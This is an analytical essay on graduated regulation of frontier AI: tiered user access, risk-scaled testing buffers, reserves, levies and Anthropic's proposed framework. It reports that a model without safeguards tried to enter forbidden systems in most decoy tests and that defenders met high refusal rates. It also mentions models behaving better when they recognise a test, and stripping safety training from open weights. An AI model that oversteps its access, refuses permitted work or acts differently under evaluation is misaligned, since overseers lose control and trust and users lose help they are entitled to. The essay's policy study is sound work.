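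## Forms that graduated AI obligations could take

A graduated AI obligation could limit who may use a model's dangerous abilities, require more testing and protection, or require larger payments. Anthropic and OpenAI already vary access as company practice, but the schemes for scaling safety work and charging developers are still proposals.

### Access that depends on the user

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. TechSpot reports that some biology researchers also got Mythos 5, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry triggers Fable 5's safeguards.

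Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so Anthropic has to assess the user. It was already planning this in October 2024, when it described a vetting process that would consider how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work would be. The vetting compensates for Mythos 5's weaker safeguards. It produces a decision rather than a score, so a customer has either Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Restrictions within Fable 5 are finer because they depend on the request. The same person can get the full model for help with a spreadsheet and a weaker model for a question about a software flaw.

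Anthropic gives up some usefulness in return. The safeguards act in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and the company admits that they sometimes catch harmless requests. In a million sessions, they could act in nearly 50,000. If 1,000 of those were real attempts at misuse, the other 49,000 or so users would get a worse answer with no gain in safety. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so these users would not get the ability that justified the higher price. Anthropic expected harmless requests to be caught less often as it continued testing.

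The weakness of this design is that the public has access to the dangerous model, and only the safeguards prevent misuse. Someone who bypasses Fable 5's safeguards gets much of Mythos 5's capability, and so does someone who takes over a trusted customer's account. A less capable public model would avoid this risk but be less useful to everyone else.

Graduated access can also become all-or-nothing in practice. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. The next day, according to the Miami Herald, the company disabled them for all customers. The order covered only some users, but a developer can restrict access only by characteristics it can verify, and nationality is hard to verify for an ordinary account.

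OpenAI has more levels of access. On 10 August 2026, it divided Daybreak, its programme for organisations that defend against cyberattacks, into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Members of the Daybreak Blue tier get OpenAI's leading general-purpose models. Some Daybreak members also get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse risky tasks (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). Fortune (2026) reports that an even smaller group, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, is testing Astra's most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

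OpenAI assesses who the user is and whether the work is defensive. It plans to extend Astra's cyber functions to Daybreak Blue once it is confident that the model has "the right calibration". No outsider can measure that, so OpenAI could widen access within a week or wait a year without breaking a rule.

Fortune reports that the company regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a strong commercial reason not to wait. The restrictions also affect the people they should help. Many defenders have met high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

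Vetting users doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves by itself, which can happen even when the customer is honest. OpenAI used decoys to test whether its models would enter forbidden systems when a task was difficult. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of comparable tests, while Astra stayed within its task, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

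### A proposal for public access tiers

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer decides who gets what. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose giving that decision to public or independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. The body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four aspects:

- capability, judged from training compute, benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities;
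- autonomy, judged on a scale that runs from answering prompts to acquiring resources or creating further agents;
- the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, such as defence or finance;
- its declared purpose and the evidence that it is safe.

The highest of the four ratings determines the tier.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Can the developer publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
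| 1 | Learning | Anyone, including anonymous users | Yes |
| 2 | Research and development | Users who face more checks as capability rises | Sometimes |
| 3 | The most capable and consequential systems | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | No |

An AI teaching assistant rated 3 for capability goes into Tier 3 even if its other ratings are all 1, so a developer can't avoid the controls by calling a powerful model educational. The rule also errs on the side of caution. If a system deserves a 2 on all four aspects, and each assessment has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly producing a 3, the system has a 34 per cent chance of landing in Tier 3. But the developer gets no credit for lowering any rating except the highest. If a model's capability and autonomy both rate 3, making it less autonomous doesn't lower its tier.

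Toh and Jain also describe a continuous limit on access. X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone, and they would allow the largest X that keeps expected harm within a regulator's tolerance. They don't specify how harm grows with access. If expected harm were h × X² and the tolerance were 1, a model with an h of 4 could have an X of 0.5, and one with an h of 100 could have an X of 0.1. But they define only the two ends of the scale, so a regulator couldn't tell a developer what an X of 0.5 means in practice. The usable part of the proposal is its three discrete tiers, although the conditions tighten gradually within Tier 2.

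A developer of a Tier 3 system would not be allowed to serve anonymous customers or publish the system's weights. Toh and Jain justify the ban on publication with experiments on Meta's Llama 2 models, in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version for less than $200 of computing. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a regulator that moved a published model to a higher tier would have no way to enforce the change.

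The scheme also needs institutions that can assign the tiers, and cooperation between countries. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak, that some developers will publish anyway, and that restricting the best models concentrates power.

### Testing and containment that scale with risk

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) adapts bank capital more closely. It proposes safety "buffers", which are requirements for testing, audits and containment that grow with a model's estimated risk. "Macro-prudential" rules address risks that build up across an industry, such as a method of attack that works on several companies' models. The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies, where the most capable versions often run first and little regulation applies. It would begin as a voluntary pilot.

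The main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Multiplying the factors gives the developer a reason to reduce any of them, unlike Toh and Jain's use of the highest rating. It also compounds errors, so a developer that understates autonomy and reach by 10 per cent each lowers the result by 19 per cent.

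Mehta works through an invented example in which about 400 researchers use a model as an agent inside a leading developer. The model has many tools and writes to a software pipeline that feeds other company systems.

| | Best estimate | Upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Compute-at-Risk | 3.15 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 |

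The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25. Mehta uses the upper end of each range, so the model falls into that tier even though its best estimate is below the threshold. This is meant to discourage secrecy, because a developer that reveals less gets wider ranges and stricter controls.

In the example, Mehta attributes the wide range for autonomy to the developer's incomplete account of the agent's tools. But a complete account would not change the tier. With autonomy settled at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, the result is 5.25 × 10^25, just inside the strictest tier. The developer would do better to narrow the range for reach. If it could show that reach was no more than 0.19, the model would leave the tier even with autonomy at 0.85.

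Another measure counts the hours experts have spent red-teaming the model, or trying to make it misbehave. Mehta multiplies each evaluator's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access to the model.

| Evaluator | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
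| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the developer is 412 short. Closing the gap would take its own team almost 1,400 more hours, but a fully independent institute with complete access would need only 412. The weights therefore reward a developer for giving outsiders more access. However, weighted hours measure effort rather than results, and a team can accumulate them by repeating old attacks without learning anything. Mehta suggests discounting repeated work.

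The last measure, a robustness score from 0 to 1, reflects how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses tools with restraint under pressure. The example model scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The score could be too high if a model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

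With these results, the developer loses convenience and speed, because it must restrict where the model can send data, stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit is complete, and give it no new users or tools. It must also pay for an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier. Mehta intends the buffers to grow in proportion to risk, but the controls in this example come in tiers, so a small change around 5 × 10^25 operations or 1,000 hours of testing could still change the controls substantially. Thresholds in testing hours are less worrying than thresholds in estimated risk, since a developer at 990 hours can reach the next one with ten more hours of real testing.

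Measuring autonomy and reach against the rest of the industry could also let a model leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer. Suppose a competitor releases an agent twice as autonomous as the previous leader. On a simple proportional scale, the upper estimate of the example model's autonomy would fall from 0.85 to 0.425, and its Compute-at-Risk would halve to 3.2 × 10^25, taking it out of the strictest tier. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but a regulator would need some fixed reference points to keep models from changing tiers in this way.

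### Averages, triggers and defences against gaming

The basic buffer would depend on measurements over a recent period, from a few weeks to a few quarters. Like the Federal Reserve's proposed averages, this would discourage window dressing, but it would also make the buffer lag behind current risk. If risk doubles every four months and the buffer follows the average of the past four months, that average will always be about 28 per cent below current risk.

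Mehta therefore adds a hard trigger. If an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a threshold declared in advance, controls tighten immediately. The graduated system then still contains a gate, so a developer near the threshold would again have a reason to skew the evaluation.

Buffers could also rise for the whole industry when capabilities advance unusually fast. A public coordinator would watch an index based mainly on the growth of the leading developers' Compute-at-Risk. The coordinator could decide how far to raise the buffers but would have to explain its decision publicly. Developers whose failure could do the most damage would face stricter company-wide requirements, much as the largest banks must hold extra capital.

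Mehta expects developers to game the measures and borrows several defences from banking. Any trained evaluator could use standard tables to rate autonomy and reach, which would limit what a developer could gain from its own ratings. The developer would publish both its own figure and the standard one, so outsiders could compare them. Auditors could check the ratings, and a material misstatement would bring penalties. Low testing hours would raise the buffer, so skimping on tests wouldn't help the developer.

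These defences need a coordinator with the power to use them. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the department's AI standards centre assess them, but neither can currently compel developers to report. A powerful coordinator could misuse the information or punish companies the government disliked, so court review and legal limits on the use of data would have to be in place from the start.

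The larger difficulty is that nobody has calibrated the measures. Mehta calls the access weights "illustrative placeholders" and the thresholds illustrative too. There is no equivalent of a bank's default records to show whether 1,000 hours is the right minimum or whether autonomy should count as much as reach. Mehta raises the objection that ratios and tiers may give a false impression of rigour, and answers that a pilot would test and correct the numbers. Until then, the measures could help people compare models and ask questions, but they couldn't show that a particular buffer was large enough.

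### Reserves, insurance and levies

A regulator could instead require a developer to hold a financial reserve that grows with the risk of its models. One scheme, similar to bank capital requirements, sets the reserve as a share of token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text a model processes and generates.

| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
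| Specialised, with a restricted field of use | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General, after an audit | Standard evaluations, strong outside red-teaming and some formal proof | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | Little or no formal proof | 20–35% or more |

The reserve rises smoothly with revenue but jumps between risk tiers. A developer with $10 billion of token revenue would need at most $1 billion in the middle tier and at least $2 billion in the top one. If each dollar in the reserve costs the developer an extra 5 cents a year, being in the top tier would cost it at least $50 million a year more. The developer would therefore have a reason to argue that its model belonged in the middle tier. Because each tier has a range of rates, it could also argue about the rate within a tier.

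Revenue is also a poor measure of potential harm. If a developer halves its price and its customers use twice as much, the reserve stays the same although the model is doing twice the work. If the developer uses a model only internally or gives the weights away, the model earns no token revenue and needs no reserve. Formal proof has a similar weakness, since it can show that an answer meets a specification without showing that the answer is harmless, and instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous when they are correct.

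The reserve would cover only part of a catastrophe. At 35 per cent, the same developer would hold $3.5 billion, less than 2 per cent of a $200 billion loss, and no reserve can compensate people who have died. An AI reserve would therefore be useful mainly as an incentive to build models that require a smaller one.

Compulsory insurance could avoid the steps between tiers, because the premium would rise with the estimated risk. If an insurer puts the chance of an accident at 0.1 per cent a year and the policy pays up to $1 billion, the expected claim is at most $1 million a year. At 0.2 per cent, it is at most $2 million. The premium would also cover the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer would estimate the risk, although the developer would supply much of the evidence. The developer would not get the premium back, whereas it would still own money held in a reserve.

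But the premium reflects only the losses the insurer would pay. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, a 0.1 per cent annual chance means $100 million of expected harm a year, a hundred times the expected claim. The developer would have little financial reason to prevent damage above the policy limit. The insurer would also have to set a price without a history of similar catastrophes, and might refuse to offer cover.

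A levy has no such limit, because the government could charge for the whole expected harm. In this example, that would be $100 million a year, or $50 million if the developer halved the risk. Behn and colleagues compare bank capital to a pollution tax, which works the same way. But somebody still has to estimate the probability. Two reasonable readings of the wording in Anthropic's August Risk Report gave estimates of remaining risk that differed by more than a factor of five, and levies based on them would differ by the same factor. A developer at any level of risk would have reason to prefer the lower reading.

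A levy that pays for oversight could be much simpler. In the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests a common industry fund as one way to pay independent evaluators, so that they don't depend on the developer they are judging. However, contributions to the fund wouldn't necessarily rise with the risk of each company's models.

### Anthropic's regulatory ladder

Anthropic published this framework in June 2026 to meet its goal of proposing a "regulatory ladder". It had announced the goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, an earlier copy of which set a deadline of 1 July and described the ladder as "requirements that scale with risk". Current models would need transparency and basic oversight. More capable ones would need stricter outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government involvement, and the most advanced might need regulation closer to that of nuclear energy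 or finance.

Anthropic has counted the framework as fulfilling this goal since 8 July. But the framework doesn't use the word "ladder", and most of its obligations apply all at once to companies that develop models using more than 10^25 training operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies that would qualify.

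A company with $499 million of AI revenue and $999 million of research spending would owe nothing under these rules, however dangerous its model. Once covered, a company would have to do the following:

- test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research;
- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify each year that it has complied;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, and a further document when it releases a materially more capable model;
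- hire an independent evaluator, which would publish its own review;
- protect its models from theft and report serious incidents within 15 days.

Some parts of the framework do scale. It requires security to match "the consequences of compromise" but gives no formula or levels for this. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations. Anthropic also expects that risk reports may need to become more frequent if progress accelerates, and that a capability threshold may eventually replace the one based on computing power.

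The developer would give up some privacy and control, because an evaluator would see unredacted reports and could publicly disagree with them. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases.

The framework also contains a gate, because Anthropic wants governments to be able to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The options include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or let it act only on the findings of the developer or the evaluator rather than on its own view of the risk. Under the second restriction, an agency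 that disagreed with a reassuring report could do nothing unless the evaluation itself was defective, so the outcome would depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

Anthropic suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposals, that policymakers start with a lighter approach and adapt it as capabilities advance. Most of the graduated obligations would therefore depend on future political decisions. Unlike a bank's capital charge, they would not rise automatically, because legislators or an agency would have to agree on each increase while AI continued to improve.

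On 19 October, Anthropic set two further policy goals. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish options for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic now thinks the speed of development may itself become an important risk, so the second goal could add a measure that the framework lacks. GovAI describes the goals in Anthropic's roadmap as non-binding.

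The designs differ in how much of the obligation really rises by degrees and in who could enforce it.

| Design | Measure | Shape | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | User's trustworthiness and the content of each request | Two versions, with finer limits on requests | Company practice, which Anthropic can change |
| OpenAI's cyber access | User's identity and defensive purpose | Several steps | Company practice, which OpenAI can change |
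| Toh and Jain's access tiers | Highest of four ratings | Three steps, with some variation inside them | Needs a regulator, and fails once weights are public |
| Mehta's buffers | Compute-at-Risk, weighted testing hours and robustness | Continuous measures, controls in tiers and a hard trigger | Voluntary at first, with audits and penalties proposed |
| Revenue reserve | Type of model and token revenue | Three ranges of rates | Needs a law; revenue is easy to audit, but the tier is open to dispute |
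| Insurance | Insurer's estimate of covered losses | Continuous up to the policy limit | A law could require proof of cover, if insurers offer it |
| Levy | Estimate of total expected harm | Continuous | Needs a law and an estimate that survives a challenge |
| Anthropic's framework | Compute and company size, then catastrophic risk | Mostly one step, plus a gate | An agency or the courts, if lawmakers adopt it |

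## When a graduated obligation works better than a gate

Governments face a similar choice with pollution. They can charge a factory for each tonne it emits or limit how much it may emit. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* shows which is better when the government doesn't know how much it will cost the factory to comply. If the government did know, it could reach the same result either way.

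### Weitzman's criterion

A limit produces the same amount of clean air however expensive the cleaning turns out to be. A charge makes the factory clean less when cleaning is expensive and more when it is cheap. That saves money, but the air may end up much dirtier than the government wanted. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a charge over a limit can be written as:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

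- Δ is the advantage in money. If it is positive, the charge is better.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of cleaning.
- C″ is how fast marginal cost rises with each further unit.
- B″ is how the benefit of one more unit changes with each further unit. It is negative, because the first units do the most good.

The charge is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls.

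Suppose a regulator wants an AI developer to supply units of protection, such as further rounds of testing and repair. At the planned amount, one more unit is expected to cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm. Marginal cost rises by $2 million per unit and is equally likely to be $4 million higher or lower than expected, so its variance, σ², is 16. The regulator can charge the developer $10 million for each missing unit or require the planned amount.

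| | Gently rising harm | Steeply rising harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in marginal benefit per unit | $0.5m | $6m |
| Ideal change in protection if costs are high | −1.6 units | −0.5 units |
| Change under the charge | −2 units | −2 units |
| Change under the fixed requirement | None | None |
| Advantage of the charge (Δ) | +$3m | −$8m |

In the gentle case, the developer should cut back a lot when costs are high, and the charge leads it to do roughly that. In the steep case, it should hardly cut back at all, so the fixed requirement is closer to the ideal. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster, so it is better to order the right number.

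The formula omits uncertainty about the benefits because it causes the same loss under both rules if it is unrelated to the costs. In AI, however, the benefits of protection are the main uncertainty, and they may well be related to the costs. A model with an unexpected ability could be both more dangerous and harder to protect. If marginal benefit is $4 million higher whenever marginal cost is $4 million higher, the advantage of the charge in the gentle case falls from +$3 million to −$5 million, because the charge makes the developer cut back on protection when it is most valuable.

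Charges work better when protection is spread across many developers whose costs vary independently, because those with low costs can do more when those with high costs do less. Dividing the steep example among five such developers changes Δ from −$8 million to +$1.6 million, which favors the charge. But this assumes that one developer's protection can replace another's, even though an attacker needs only one unprotected model.

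*Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the criterion to governments that affect one another's pollution. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still compare its own two slopes. Governments regulating the same few AI models would share most of their uncertainties, so they would not meet this condition.

AI release also differs from the theory in other ways. Weitzman assumes that a firm can supply any amount and that the regulator can observe how much it supplied, whereas a developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, and people dispute how dangerous the model is. Weitzman also compares one price with one quantity because both are simple, and accepts that a more complicated scheme, such as a two-tier price, might work better than either. The formula is therefore most useful as a reminder to look at how steeply harm rises.

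Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies similar reasoning to the pace of AI development. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, while fixing the share of computing power that goes to research fixes the dates and lets the risk vary. In Gan's scenario, a developer can delay for 12 months before a rival catches up. The ceiling would require a delay of 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. These numbers are based on other people's judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

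### What graduation improves

In the earlier example, safeguards cost $300 million and applied from a score of 50. Suppose their cost instead rises evenly from zero at a score of 40 to $300 million at 60, or $15 million a point. If tests measure a model at 49 when its true score is 51, the developer saves $30 million rather than $300 million, which means much less depends on a single determination. But a developer whose model scores 43 instead of 45 also saves $30 million, whereas under the gate it would have saved nothing. As the comparison of shading showed, graduation spreads the temptation to shade scores over more firms without removing it.

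*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that thresholds based on estimated risk may encourage artificially low estimates. It recommends that, until the estimates improve, such thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A formula that converts a score directly into a duty would go against this advice.

Graduation can also bring some safeguards into use earlier. Suppose a developer has three measures available, and their effects simply add up.

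| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Worth applying if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $10m | $200m | 5% |
| Classifiers | $60m | $300m | 20% |
| Restricted access | $200m | $400m | 50% |
| All three together | $270m | $900m | 30% |

A single gate that applies all three measures together should act when the chance of danger reaches 30 per cent. If the chance is 15 per cent, the developer goes without monitoring that would have cost $10 million and prevented an expected $30 million of harm. If it is 40 per cent, the developer restricts access at a cost of $200 million to prevent an expected $160 million of harm. Because each measure is either on or off, the best arrangement here is a series of gates, one at each measure's own threshold, which avoids both mistakes. Adding a safety buffer to the single gate would start all three measures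 earlier, which is wasteful if one of them is expensive.

A gate also gives a developer no reward for reducing a model's score from 80 to 60, or from 40 to 20. A levy on the whole expected harm would reward both. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that taxes can be particularly effective at changing behaviour, but that a badly designed one can encourage gaming or burden the wrong companies. A tax also needs something measurable to apply to. Utilities already record how much electricity and water a data centre uses, but nobody can measure catastrophic risk that way. A developer would be rewarded for lowering its measured risk even if the actual risk stayed the same. German banks, for example, reported low probabilities of default for loans that defaulted just as often as others. The incentive improves safety only if the measure is hard to lower without reducing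 the danger.

A graduated rule would probably produce more disputes than a gate, but each would matter less and might be easier to settle. If a developer scores its model at 48 and an outside evaluator scores it at 52, a gate at 50 forces someone to decide who is right. Under the graduated rule, the two sides are $60 million apart and could agree on the midpoint. But a developer with a score of 42 would also have something to dispute, and companies would argue about where the duties should start and how fast they should rise. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that developers' risk thresholds are often implicit in their responses, such as restricting access, rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. A regulator writing a formula would have to settle questions that such thresholds leave open.

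### Irreversible releases

Nobody can recall published weights, so raising a charge later can't correct a mistaken release. Suppose releasing a model brings $400 million of benefits, with a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous and causes $5 billion of harm. Publishing the weights now is worth $150 million on average. Suppose also that six months of tests would settle whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefits by $50 million. Waiting is much better even though publishing now has a positive expected value, because the developer would release the model only if it was safe, which is worth 95 per cent of $350 million, or $332.5 million.

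The result changes if the company runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model after release. Suppose it releases the model now and withdraws it if the tests show danger, and that a dangerous model would do $500 million of harm before withdrawal. Releasing now is worth about $355 million, even if we count no benefits from a dangerous model. Restricted access with close monitoring can then be better than waiting.

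The argument for a hard stop is therefore much stronger for published weights than for access the company can withdraw. But withdrawing access doesn't undo an attack that has already happened, and it doesn't help if someone has stolen the weights. If the model could cause a catastrophe within days, a hosted release may be as irreversible as publishing the weights.

### Safeguards that work only when complete

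Suppose a thief can steal a model's weights by ten routes and will look for one that is open. Closing nine may achieve almost nothing until the tenth is closed too. If the regulator charges $10 million for each open route, and the last one costs $50 million to close, the developer will leave it open and pay the $10 million. The developer saves $40 million by doing so, even if complete protection would prevent $300 million of harm to society.

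To get the right result, the regulator would have to charge about $300 million for having any route open and give no credit for closing the first nine, which would make the charge a gate. Weitzman describes a similar problem in manufacturing, where a shortage of one specialised ball bearing can leave the rest of the production line idle. The harm from a shortage rises so steeply that telling producers how many to make works better than setting a price.

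Security can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attacker. Closing the easiest routes may keep out criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. Stopping the most capable states will probably require help from the national security community, according to the RAND report that Anthropic cited. A graduated rule should therefore measure security by the kinds of attacker it keeps out, and count a kind only if the protection against it is complete. A graduated rule is easier to apply to classifiers, because blocking 90 per cent of dangerous requests is usually better than blocking 80 per cent. But if an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, the improvement may be worth much less than it appears.

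### A charge as permission

Developers might treat a charge as the price of doing something dangerous. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted the parents who collected their children late at ten centres over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for being at least 10 minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

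| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and the fine convinced them that the worst consequence was a small payment. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works this way, and suggest that a very large one would stop lateness.

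In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with online surveys about day care and income tax. People said they would break the rules less when there were fines, and they returned to their original answers when the fines ended. There was little sign that fines had weakened their social motives. These results make it unwise to assume that the effect is general, but they don't refute the field study, because people answering a survey may not behave as they would at a real day-care centre.

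Companies also differ from parents. A levy equal to the whole expected harm is meant to let a developer pay and proceed, at least when money can compensate the victims. The danger is a levy that is too low or that covers harm money can't repair. Faivre and Cen think that some violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation, and the same objection applies more strongly to mass deaths. A company can also treat passing a gate's required test as permission, and may then feel no duty to look for other risks.

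### Enforcement and commitment

Governments often ban things that economists would tax. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) attributes this to the cost of enforcement. If a town bans alcohol sales on Sundays, an inspector driving past can see that a shop is breaking the law. If the town taxes Sunday sales instead, the inspector has to go through the accounts to find out whether the shop recorded Sunday sales as Saturday's.

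Suppose, in their model, that an inspector gains 10 from proving a violation and spends 4 proving it in court, so the inspector enforces the ban. If detecting unpaid tax costs a further 8, nobody will enforce the tax, because it would cost 12 to gain 10. A ban that stops some worthwhile sales may then be better than a tax nobody collects. If detection costs only 3, the inspector will enforce the tax, which is then the better rule because shops that benefit most from Sunday trading can pay to stay open. Behn and colleagues apply this reasoning to banks, whose sophisticated capital rules left supervisors with a great deal to check.

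The argument favours AI gates only when outsiders can see whether a company has crossed the line. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights or a required safety report, but finding out whether the model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon takes much the same testing as a graduated rule would. Weitzman notes a similar difficulty with open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. An AI regulator might do better to check that a company is running its classifiers than to charge it for an estimated probability of misuse.

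A clear threshold can also help a company commit to safeguards. Anthropic reports that its thresholds made safeguards a requirement for launching models, which pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and there is no similar company without thresholds to compare it with. Still, a deadline tied to a product launch probably concentrates effort. But when the next safeguards looked impossible for Anthropic to meet alone, it dropped its general promise to pause.

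### What a continuous rule needs

A continuous rule needs a scale on which equal differences mean the same thing throughout. If the probability of default on a bank's loans rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the bank should expect one more default per hundred loans, and the same is true of a rise from 4 to 5 per cent. Differences in capability scores have no such fixed meaning. Suppose one test gives three models scores of 20, 50 and 80, and another gives them 60, 70 and 80. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but nobody knows which shows the true distances between them. A levy of $1 million a point would charge the middle model $50 million on one test and $70 million on the other. A gate that stops only the most capable model works equally well with either test because it requires only the correct ranking.

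The regulator must also be able to check estimates against outcomes. The German study had nearly 300,000 yearly observations of loans, but there is almost no data on catastrophic AI harms. Even if ten developers operated for five years without a catastrophe, the annual risk for each could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Showing that the risk was below 0.1 per cent a year would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, whereas a bank can collect 3,000 loan-years in twelve months. Old evidence also loses value faster in AI, because developers replace their models every few months.

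Regulators could instead count smaller failures, such as users getting around a classifier or agents accessing systems without authorization. These happen often enough to test some predictions. A developer that expects ten bypasses a month and finds forty should have to revise its estimate. But someone would still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is given the number of bypasses.

Finally, the obligation must be divisible. A bank can add one euro of capital, and a developer can add an hour of testing, monitor another 1 per cent of sessions or admit fewer customers to a trial. But a developer can't usefully publish half of a model's weights.

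A financial reserve is also easy to divide, but it can't undo an AI catastrophe the way a bank's equity can fully absorb a loan loss. It reduces the danger only by giving the company something to lose.

That incentive can be very weak. Suppose a developer has a reserve of $3.5 billion and could cause a catastrophe that costs $200 billion. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the annual chance of this from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. This would reduce society's expected loss by $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss from its reserve by only $1.75 million, so the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard just to protect the reserve. If each dollar in the reserve costs an extra 5 cents a year, the developer is spending $175 million a year to maintain it, enough to pay for more than eight such safeguards. A lower reserve requirement for companies with good safeguards would strengthen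 the incentive, but the regulator would then have to estimate the risk again.

A formula's specificity is another reason for caution. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends that governments start mainly with broad principles and close oversight while people understand frontier AI poorly, and make the rules more specific over time. A continuous formula is about as specific as a rule can be, so on this view it should come late and apply first to things regulators can already measure.

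### Rising duties below a hard stop

A regulator can combine a graduated obligation with a gate, making divisible duties rise with capability and keeping a hard stop for the point beyond which a mistake could be catastrophic. One company's framework listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already does roughly this. The company releases low-risk systems with monitoring, restricts or withholds systems when it identifies a risk, and doesn't release high-risk ones. Mehta's combination of graduated buffers and a hard trigger is more elaborate.

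Some theoretical work supports combining a charge with a gate. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator that doesn't know how a firm will learn about a new technology and wants the best result in the worst case. The best policy is a fixed tax with a hard quota, which the regulator can change as it becomes more or less optimistic about safety. The tax doesn't rise with risk, so the result supports adding a hard limit to a charge more than it supports obligations that increase with risk.

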